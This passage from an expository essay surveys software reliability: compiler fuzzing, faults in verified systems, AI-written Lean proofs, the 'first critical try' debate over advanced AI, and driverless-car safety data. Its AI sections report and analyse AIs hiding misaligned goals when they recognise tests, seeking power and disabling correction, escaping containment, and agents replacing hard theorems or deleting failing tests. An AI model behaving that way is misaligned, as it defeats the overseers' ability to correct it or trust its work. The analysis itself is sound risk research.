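Testers have since looked for faults in proved software, which helps check how much the proofs achieved. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if it gives different results when built with different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. This method fails if compilers share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's student programs did, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

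In three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, researchers reported more than 325 new faults in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six faults in CompCert's front end, the unproved part that reads the source code. One of them made CompCert treat −1 as larger than 1 in a comparison.

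Two more errors in CompCert came from its model of the processor, which omitted the size limit on a 16-bit field. CompCert therefore produced instructions containing a number too large for that field. The assembler, which runs next, rejected those instructions, so they did no harm.

Csmith tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations from its middle stages, though it had found faults in those stages of every other compiler it tested. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, although Csmith's test programs left out some features of C, including floating-point numbers and recursion.

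### Sixteen faults in three proved systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has a proof that the copies stay consistent. The team found 16 faults:

| Where the fault was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
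| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one arrived in two |
| Tools that check or build the program | 3 | IronFleet's tool could pass an incorrect program if the operating system interrupted the check |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not rule out carrying out a request twice if the network duplicated a message |

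Another of Verdi's faults let a client hide a second command inside a request, after which the server returned wrong values to later requests.

In more than eight months of looking, the team found no faults in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the team found many such faults in the records of mature systems without proofs. Most of the 16 faults in the proved systems were in a few hundred lines at the edge of the proved code, where the proofs relied on assumptions about the real network and disk. The team built a tool to test those edges, and it could detect 13 of the 16 faults.

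Three prototypes are a small sample, and the team may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Even so, one of these systems could have crashed on its first day of use, because it is ordinary for a request to arrive in two pieces over a network.

### The probability of perfection

A proved program may therefore still fail, but a failure rate is an awkward measure of that uncertainty. The program probably has no dangerous fault, and if it has one, nobody knows how often it will cause a failure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, instead use the probability of perfection, which is the probability that the program will never fail in the dangerous way being considered, even if it has harmless faults.

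They apply this to systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. At Sizewell B, for example, either the complex computer system or its simpler backup can shut down the reactor. Suppose that the complex channel fails on a fraction p of demands, and that the simple channel has a probability q of being imperfect. Then:

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ p × q

The argument has four steps:

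1. If the simple channel is perfect, it handles every demand, so the two can't fail together.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does.
3. A joint failure then requires the complex channel to fail on this demand and the simple channel to be imperfect.
4. The simple channel is either perfect or imperfect for good, whatever the demand. A failure of the complex channel on one demand therefore doesn't make the simple channel any more likely to be imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

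Step 4 doesn't work for two failure rates, because the same demands may be hard for both channels. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and all the failures come from a hard 1% of demands, on which each channel fails a tenth of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million demands. The true rate is 100 times higher, at 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. But if the simple channel has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, one in a million is a safe upper limit on the chance that both channels fail on a demand, even if an imperfect simple channel would fail on exactly the same demands as the other.

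The two one-in-a-million risks also grow differently over time. A system that fails once in a million demands has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 demands. For the system whose simple channel may be perfect, that chance can't exceed 0.1% over any number of demands, because the simple channel has a 99.9% chance of never failing. Perfection therefore matters more over a long service life than on a first run.

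In practice nobody knows p and q, and doubts about one may spread to the other. If the complex channel fails in testing because its makers misunderstood the task, the makers of the simple channel may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that could defeat both channels:

chance of failure ≤ C + p × q

Their example uses one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for p and one in 100 for q. The total is 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. Lowering q to one in 10,000 would make p × q a hundred times smaller but would only about halve the total, so better proofs soon stop helping if the shared requirements remain in doubt. Burns and Littlewood give an example of a faulty requirement in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. If the specified response time is too long to keep an aircraft stable, both channels can meet it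 every time and the aircraft will still be unsafe.

In a similar case in 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying over Europe stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer that controlled the movement of fuel between tanks produced the right commands but could not send them. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace this to a mistaken idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer was working properly, which was in the requirements for both the computers and the warning system.

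Estimating q is hard. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that expert judgement of the specification, the proof and the tests could credibly put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for suitable software, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A base rate would require a reference class of similar proved programs. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that q is below one in 100 would take about 300 such programs, all perfect, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Confirming that each program is perfect would also be difficult.

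The few proved programs that testers have examined closely don't support a low q for whole systems. CompCert and all three systems in the 2017 study had faults somewhere. But they are much larger than the simple channel Littlewood and Rushby have in mind, so this evidence may be too pessimistic for a few hundred lines of code that only decide when to shut down a reactor.

### Proofs written by AI systems

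Until recently, proving a program correct took too much work for most projects. AI systems have changed this, partly because a proof checker tests each step the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the AI can try again when a step is wrong. Many of the new proofs use Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. In one task in *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write a program that can reveal tampering with stored data and prove it correct. It proved all 79 required statements in about 6,000 lines.

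*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a larger case, in which coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert and its proofs to Lean in six weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the original took six years. The agents had the finished original to follow, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster they would have been from scratch.

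The same article reports that in November 2026 a team at Google DeepMind, working with Gemini 4 agents, verified the encryption code in the Signal messaging application. The team worked on the compiled program, so they did not have to trust a compiler, but they needed a formal model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. The agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million to connect the protocol to the machine instructions.

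UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the project took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol. The team found no new faults. When they tried the method on older versions of Signal with known faults, the proofs failed, as they should have. This is a useful check on the specification, which would be too weak if a faulty version could satisfy it.

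Testers have attacked at least one program that AI agents both wrote and proved: lean-zip, a file compressor built by ten agents. By one of its main theorems, compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also does not cover a damaged or malicious file that the compressor did not produce.

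kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how an AI agent ran lean-zip about 106 million times in April 2026 on inputs designed to break it. The agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, though such faults have troubled compression programs for decades. As with CompCert, the faults it did find lay outside the proof. A 156-byte file claiming to contain an enormous amount of data could crash the part that reads archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. The agent also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

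AI systems can also produce a valid proof of the wrong thing. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on tools for Lean, explains that users can add their own axioms and commands, so a file may pass the basic check without proving the intended theorem. A stricter check compares the file with a separate copy of the theorem and allows only three standard axioms. It can still accept a bad proof if someone has put unchecked material into Lean's memory, which some other tools guard against.

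### Stating the right requirements

Some teams now let agents write proofs but keep control of the specification. Under the rules in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an agent working on a proof can't change the specification, the axioms or the program without a person's approval. Otherwise, an agent that could not prove a theorem might replace it with an easier one.

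*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project with a similar rule. Its agents completed 22 proofs about a widely used compression library and found places where the code relied on operations the C standard leaves undefined. But a well-known attack on that library came through its build and release process, and a proof about the decoder would not have stopped it.

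The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, less than 2% of the effort that went into the proof. If the proof had taken almost no effort, writing the specification would have been most of the work of verification. Proof already takes much less effort for some protocols. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, a task that had previously taken three specialists five months.

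Making proof less work also helps with updates, which caused trouble on the Shuttle and the A320. After one change to less than 5% of seL4's code, redoing the proof took about a person-year. Faced with that much work, a team may put off a useful change or skip the new proof.

Specifications contain faults too. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* reported three faults in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Two were in the mathematical specification and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete. Cryspen had just written that nobody had found a fault in its verified code. The two companies were quarrelling publicly, so Symbolic Software had a motive to make the faults sound serious.

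As a rough illustration, suppose that programs of some kind reach their users with an average of 20 coding faults and 2 requirement faults, and that proof removes all the coding faults but none of the requirement faults. The average number of faults falls by 91%. But if requirement faults occur independently, the chance that a program contains at least one fault falls only from almost 100% to 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. The chance of a failure on the first run may fall by much more or much less than 91%, depending on how often the remaining faults cause failures.

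AI systems can draft specifications as well as proofs, as the Signal project's agents did. People then have to check that the drafts match what they intended, and there may be a lot to check. DeepMind's agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review. If that means 1% of all the Lean they wrote, it is about 65,000 lines, over seven times the length of seL4's C code. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, warn in Inc. Russia that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security. The same article quotes Will Wilson, head of the software testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the verified code with its own tests.

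## Does the software record apply to advanced AI? The debate from 2012 to 2026

The guess that close to 100% of complex programs surprise their programmers came up in an argument about human extinction. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, considered a plan to design an AI far more capable than people, prove the design safe and have 100 leading experts check the work. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute studied how to build such an AI safely, asked how anyone could know that in advance.

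In the online discussion that followed, one participant tried to justify the figure in two steps. The participant guessed that nearly every complex program does something unforeseen when it first runs, and that unforeseen behaviour is probably fatal in an AI that will gain access to the outside world and quickly improve itself. In the participant's example, someone misplaces a decimal point in a setting for human comfort, such as the temperature or the length of the working week, and the AI might then ruin the economy at best and end life on Earth at worst. The participant admitted having no data for either step.

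Most of the replies were about the first step. One person suggested looking at safety-critical code, such as NASA's. Another quoted the Shuttle's figure of one error per version, but added that it followed years of debugging and that NASA could test its program in isolation. A third suspected that people meant different things by "first run". A fourth found 90% plausible if there were only one chance to switch the AI on, with no tests of its parts, no isolation and no agreement among experts that it was safe, but 90% seemed too high if those precautions were taken.

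The history of conventional software supports these replies. The Shuttle's first flight carried at least four potentially fatal faults, and none caused a failure. Since 2012, however, the pessimists have argued less about how many faults a program has than about whether anyone will get a second try.

### The first critical try

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. This is the first time they run an AI so capable that misaligned behaviour would kill everyone. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but nobody would survive to learn from a bad enough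 failure of a stronger one.

Yudkowsky attributes nearly all the danger to the lack of retries. He argues that with unlimited retries, researchers would learn within a hundred years which ideas work, and that with a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He also sets a low standard for success in the list. He would accept an AI powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%.

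Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics including Will MacAskill and Clara Collier complained that the book had not updated the argument enough to reflect progress in machine learning. In May 2026, Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) restated the argument with examples from spaceflight and war. The argument depends on three premises: some run of an AI will be irrecoverable, that run will differ in important ways from all earlier ones, and what people learn beforehand will not be enough.

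### Viking 1 and Mars Observer

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Its engineers had foreseen the need for repairs and built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 NASA sent an update that changed how far the battery could discharge. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing but never regained contact.

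Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that a means of recovery does not make a project recoverable. Wings keep an aeroplane up, but it still has weight and will fall if they stop working. Similarly, a plan to switch off or retrain a misbehaving AI fails if the AI's behaviour has disabled the switch.

NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, launched in September 1992 and fell silent 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA lost the probe even though it had experience with earlier ones, tests in conditions similar to those in space, exact knowledge of the relevant physics and years to plan. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers should expect to do worse, because they understand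 their systems far less well than NASA understood space.

Neither loss is direct evidence about how software behaves on its first run. Viking 1 failed after six years of service, and NASA got its very difficult landing right the first time. Mars Observer was probably lost because of a valve problem. Yudkowsky chose both cases because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate.

A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay came closer to one with figures for cubesats, which are small, cheap satellites. About half of those launched up to around 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. The share later fell to about 20%, mainly because serious companies launched many copies of the same design and beginners could buy parts that had already flown. The FAA's figures for rockets follow a similar pattern, and newcomers fail far more often than experienced developers.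 These counts mix software with hardware, but they suggest that experience with similar systems greatly lowers the odds of failure. It is less clear how similar today's AI systems are to the ones that worry Yudkowsky.

### Whether some run must be irrecoverable

A critical try need not be dangerous. The philosopher Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. Yudkowsky's third historical example has a similar weakness. France spent years building the Maginot Line, lost to Germany in 1940 and could not go back to build a better one. But as one commenter pointed out, Germany also had only one try and won.

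Another commenter asked whether "one try" adds anything to saying that extinction is permanent, since extinction from an asteroid impact would be permanent too. Someone replied that an asteroid sets a deadline. If there is time for two missions to deflect it, people can learn from the first failure before the second attempt. A try is critical in the stronger sense when the attempt itself can prevent the next one, as when an AI disables the people who would have corrected it.

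For Carlsmith, a critical try begins when some AI, or some group of AIs, could disempower all of humanity if it tried. There are four versions, which require different things to go wrong.

| Which AIs could take over | What would have to happen | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks this situation is |
|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single AI |
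| Several acting together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several acting separately within a short time | All of them seek power in that time | Harder still, because blocking communication between them is not enough |
| Several acting separately over a long time | All of them seek power at some point | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct the early cases |

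The first premise is therefore uncertain, though Carlsmith expects at least the second situation to probably arise if development continues unchecked. Using AIs to restrain one another also has the weakness that Knight and Leveson found in N-version programming. Suppose five AI monitors each have a 10% chance of failing to stop a rogue system. If they fail independently, all five fail once in 100,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same fault, all five may fail in 10% of cases, as the Shuttle's four computers froze together. Carlsmith adds that a war, or one AI's visible attempt to seize power, could give many others a reason to act at the same time.

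### How different the critical run will be

Developers can train and test an AI only where its mistakes are survivable. Yudkowsky infers that its good behaviour must carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, which he considers a large change. The 2026 essay compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. A dishonest borrower could repay the ten and steal the billion without any change in character, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing.

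Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disagrees about the size of the change. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects developers to keep training their systems as abilities rise gradually, so their methods never have to handle one drastic leap. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly argues that the methods OpenAI used on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need methods that keep working from one version to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

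Small steps don't reduce the total risk by themselves. Twenty steps that each carry an independent 2% chance of irrecoverable failure carry a 33% chance in total. Small steps help if the early failures are mild enough to learn from and resemble the later ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave an example where they would not help. If a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, exploding one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large would not make the full-sized bomb safe, unless the smaller explosions gave some warning.

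A capable AI may also recognise that people are testing it. In the discussion of the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared this to a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 whenever astronauts are aboard. Many other calculations depend on the variable, but engineers can't read the code to find out how.

This makes tests less likely to reveal a problem. Suppose an AI would misbehave in one real use out of 100. A thousand tests that it could not tell from real use would almost certainly reveal the problem. But if it recognised 99% of the tests and behaved well in those, the same thousand tests would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. More tests of the same kind would help slowly, and tests that it always recognised would not help at all. Tests of aircraft and rockets have also missed plenty of faults,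 but by accident. A critic of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that developers' current checks depend heavily on models not yet being able to hide misaligned goals, and that developers can rely on this less as models improve.

### How much earlier experience helps

Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment before then. Researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and measure how well they understand what happens inside an AI. Carlsmith notes that developers might catch an AI trying to seize power and learn from that. He also cites the Moon landing as a complex technical task that people got right the first time, after enough practice in similar but less risky situations.

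In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky rejects the stronger claim. He says earlier probes taught NASA a lot, and Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them, but NASA had not learned enough. The two sides are therefore closer than they seemed in 2022. Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism commenters were debating, called the remaining difference a "quantitative disagreement" and credited this point to another participant. Marks thinks each new level of ability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that the size of that chance depends on how much time people have with weaker systems, how well they use it, and how closely those systems resemble the next ones.

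Nobody in this exchange measured how much of the earlier record carries over to advanced AI. The Moon landing and Mars Observer show that a first attempt can succeed and that careful preparation can fail, but a forecaster would need to count all comparable attempts. The record of conventional software suggests that how much carries over depends on details. Ariane 4's guidance program had flown successfully for years, but a single difference in Ariane 5's trajectory made that experience misleading.

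Deception is the main example in the argument over details. Yudkowsky suggests that many alignment problems, including an AI deliberately looking better aligned than it is, will not appear in AIs too weak to be dangerous. If deception appears at a typical time for these problems, about half of the others will first appear after it, when an AI may already be hiding them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of the dangerous ones, produce each in a realistic form and find solutions that still worked on stronger systems.

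Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance too. If they solve it, they can study the later problems in systems that no longer hide them. Failure would already be fatal, so the later problems would hardly matter. This is a good answer to the claim that half of the problems must stay hidden, but it means everything depends on solving deception in time.

Kokotajlo guessed that people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through a single critical try, even with the usual optimism of large projects. But Kokotajlo expects several such tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If each try has an independent one-in-three chance of failure, at least one failure in two tries is more likely than not.

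| Chance of failure on each critical try | After 1 try | After 2 tries | After 5 tries | After 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 56% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |

The later columns assume that the tries are independent, so they overstate the chance of failure if the tries share a method. In the extreme case, the method either works every time or fails on the first try, and the chance of failure stays at one in three however many tries follow. Kokotajlo also takes into account secrecy, competition and poor understanding of how AI works in his overall estimate of an 80% or 90% chance of failure on the companies' current path. These are judgements about institutions, which counts of software faults cannot confirm or refute. His estimate of the total risk is lower because governments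 might agree on rules that change the path.

Christiano is confident in experiments but still not confident about the outcome. In the 2022 essay, he sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for resistance. He doubts that an arbitrarily intelligent AI could safely maximize any reward used in training. He also expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. If so, commercial failures would not force them to solve it, even if experiments could have shown them how.

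### How learned systems differ from written programs

Most methods in the software record assume that people wrote the program. In a learned system, training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the outputs score well, and no programmer chooses any of those numbers. Fault density has no clear meaning for such a system because there are no lines of instructions to count, and an inspection team like Fagan's would have no instructions to paraphrase.

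Some researchers think learned systems are safer than the comparison with software suggests. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, put the chance of doom at around 5%. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) objects to comparisons with rockets and computer security. According to a reader's summary, Pope argues that swapping one component of a learned system for another often makes little difference to what it does, whereas swapping a rocket's components can make it fail. People who agreed with Pope added that developers can usually double a model's size or its training data without breaking it. Conventional programs are more brittle; Ariane 5, for example, was destroyed because one number was too large for its format.

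Others replied that this evidence concerns an AI's capabilities, while the rocket comparison was about its goals. A rocket with perfect engines will still miss the Moon if someone doubles the thrust in one manoeuvre. Pope's point is a strong answer to the 2012 worry about a misplaced decimal point, because learned systems tolerate many small random errors. It is weaker against the worry that training rewards slightly the wrong thing, because that error is systematic and more training may reinforce it.

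Pope also doubts that computer security is the right model. Attackers search for the one input in a billion that breaks a program, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. Pope argues that the training process is not an attacker and compares it to raising a child, which most parents manage without thinking like security engineers. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce a misaligned AI.

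Learned systems look clearly harder to repair than conventional software. When the Shuttle's computers froze in a simulator, IBM's team found the routine responsible, saw that nothing had reset its counter, then searched the whole program for similar mistakes and found 17 more. Developers of a learned system can train it on better examples, but they usually can't identify the cause of a failure or confirm that they have removed it. Yudkowsky warns that a problem suppressed by a first patch may return when the system becomes more capable. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant argued that nobody knows what goals current models have or how to choose them reliably. Another replied that training has at least changed the models' behaviour, since newer ones are less likely to delete tests that their code fails.

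Littlewood's advice to treat a repaired program as new poses a particular problem for advanced AI. If developers retrain a model every few weeks, and each round can change any part of its behaviour, no version can build up a long failure-free record. Earlier versions still provide some evidence, but how much is a matter of judgement.

Better tools for looking inside a model could reduce this disadvantage. Kokotajlo places much of the remaining hope in them, because they might reveal a dangerous system early enough to turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Finding a fault makes a system safer only if people have the time and the will to act on it, however, and someone replied to Kokotajlo that the company would continue anyway for fear that a competitor would catch up.

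### From unexpected behaviour to catastrophe

The second step of the 2012 argument, from unforeseen behaviour to disaster, had little support in the discussion. It combines three probabilities:

chance of catastrophe = chance of unexpected behaviour × chance that it is dangerous enough × chance that nobody stops it in time

If the first term is 100%, the second is 10% and the third is one in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. If the second and third are instead 50% and 90%, the chance is 45%. The guess that the first term is close to 100% is compatible with both results, so nearly all of the disagreement is about the other two.

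Random faults in conventional software usually make it less effective. Ariane 5's overflow destroyed the rocket but did not make it steer skilfully towards another target. Few of the Shuttle's software faults could have killed the crew, and only under rare conditions. If AI failures were like this, AI systems would often surprise their makers but rarely cause catastrophes.

The pessimists expect a different kind of failure. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources, improve itself and seem friendly until it was sure of winning. If so, dangerous behaviour would be a normal result of having the wrong goal, and the AI would try to keep people from stopping it. The second and third probabilities would then both be high for a sufficiently capable AI. Christiano finds this reasoning too loose to justify Yudkowsky's confidence, but agrees that powerful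 AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity.

The closest parallel in the software record is a faulty requirement in a system with a lot of control. MCAS on the 737 MAX worked as Boeing had specified and repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections. It had no goal of its own and could not plan around the pilots, but it was still more dangerous than it would have been if it had simply stopped running.

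The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about the later probabilities, because a record without harm is informative only if the systems could have done the harm. The behavior of an AI that could not have taken over if it tried is little evidence of what a more capable one would do, just as years of low-altitude flights would not test how an aircraft behaves at 40,000 feet. Pope's 5% is far lower than Kokotajlo's figure, but it would still be an extraordinary risk by the standards of any industry in the software record. US rules, for example, allow rocket launches an average of at most one public casualty per 10,000 launches.

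### Proof without a full specification

Karnofsky's 2012 estimate was for an AI that already had a proof. Yudkowsky replied at the time that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, and that most goals that look reasonable at first would be fatal even if the AI provably kept them. An AI that had to make its user as happy as possible might persuade the user to take drugs. The proof would be valid but the requirement would be wrong, as with the bank program that let a customer withdraw a negative amount.

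Another participant in the 2012 discussion suggested dividing an AI into small modules, specifying each one's inputs and outputs tightly, and testing the modules separately before combining them. Someone else replied that the hard part is getting from certified modules to a certified whole. Starliner's team, for example, tested its mission in pieces and missed faults that a longer run with the real equipment would have exposed. A learned system is harder to divide than conventional software because its parts don't have separate, written-down jobs.

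Yudkowsky now says that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe. One commenter agreed that any proof must rely on facts about the physical world, but argued that a critical core of an AI should correspond exactly to a mathematical model and have a formal proof. Cryptographers already work this way, proving a protocol secure under stated assumptions and then taking care that the real system meets them. Such a proof would justify much more trust than tests alone, but it requires an AI with a core that people can describe mathematically, and today's leading models are not built that way.

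Proofs could help sooner with the ordinary software around an AI. Engineers can specify that a program must not read certain files or reach a network without defining human welfare. The proof of the seL4 kernel holds even if the programs running on it are malicious, which is the right assumption for an AI that might be an adversary. Littlewood and Rushby's formula, C + p × q, gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose an AI has a one in 10 chance of trying to escape, and the barrier around it has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Together these contribute one in 10,000 to the risk of escape. But if there is also a one in 100 chance that the AI persuades someone to give it access, the total is 1.01%, and a perfect proof of the barrier would lower it only to 1%.

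## Driverless cars and learned components in aircraft, 2016 to 2026

Driverless cars are the largest trial so far of safety assurance for learned systems. They combine conventional code with components trained on examples to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do. A failure can kill someone, but the company can usually stop the fleet and correct the software, so it does not face a first critical try in Yudkowsky's sense. The company can also count the cars' failures, which nobody can yet do for the AI systems that worry him.

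### The miles needed to match human drivers

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 the US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Let R be the chance of completing one mile without a death. A fleet with exactly the human death rate would complete n miles without a death with probability Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability has to be 5%:

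n = ln 0.05 / ln R = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the 3/p rule for failure-free hours, applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's driverless fleet had 55 cars at the time and had covered 1.3 million miles in six years.

A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also worked out the distances for tests that allow some failures.

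| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that companies could not establish the cars' death rate by test driving before release. They recommended other kinds of test, limited pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that releasing the cars early might improve them faster and save more lives overall, but that a public backlash after a crash could end the industry.

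### Many small first runs

Developers bring a driverless fleet into use in stages:

1. They run the software in simulated traffic. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest US fleet, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver.
2. They stage difficult situations with real cars on a closed track.
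3. They drive on public roads with a trained person at the wheel who can take over.
4. They remove that person, but only in a small area.
5. They add districts, cities, types of road and passengers.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In Phoenix its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo added freeway rides in November 2025. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that the company first offered them only to some riders.

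Each of these steps is a first run under new conditions, with few cars and few people at risk. This limits the harm from a surprise but also makes a surprise less likely to appear. A fault that causes one crash per million miles would have had a 7% chance of causing a crash in Phoenix in 2020, but would have caused about 21 crashes there in 2024 if left uncorrected. Staged release therefore helps find frequent faults while few people are at risk, but rare faults tend to emerge when the fleet is already large.

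### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, or about 3 instead of 58.

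The figures for human drivers come from police records and local mileage, for surface streets only. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. It also adds an allowance for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, since driverless-car companies have to report theirs. Without this allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%.

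*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These judgements were subjective, but three people made them and resolved their disagreements. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

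The two studies disagree widely about some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds 35% fewer reportable crashes. In Austin, Waymo finds 84% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS finds 4% more reportable crashes, though from a small sample. The studies cover different periods and outcomes, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. For San Francisco, IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the crowded streets where its cars spend their time. The estimated benefit in one city can therefore depend heavily on the comparison, though both studies find fewer crashes for Waymo overall.

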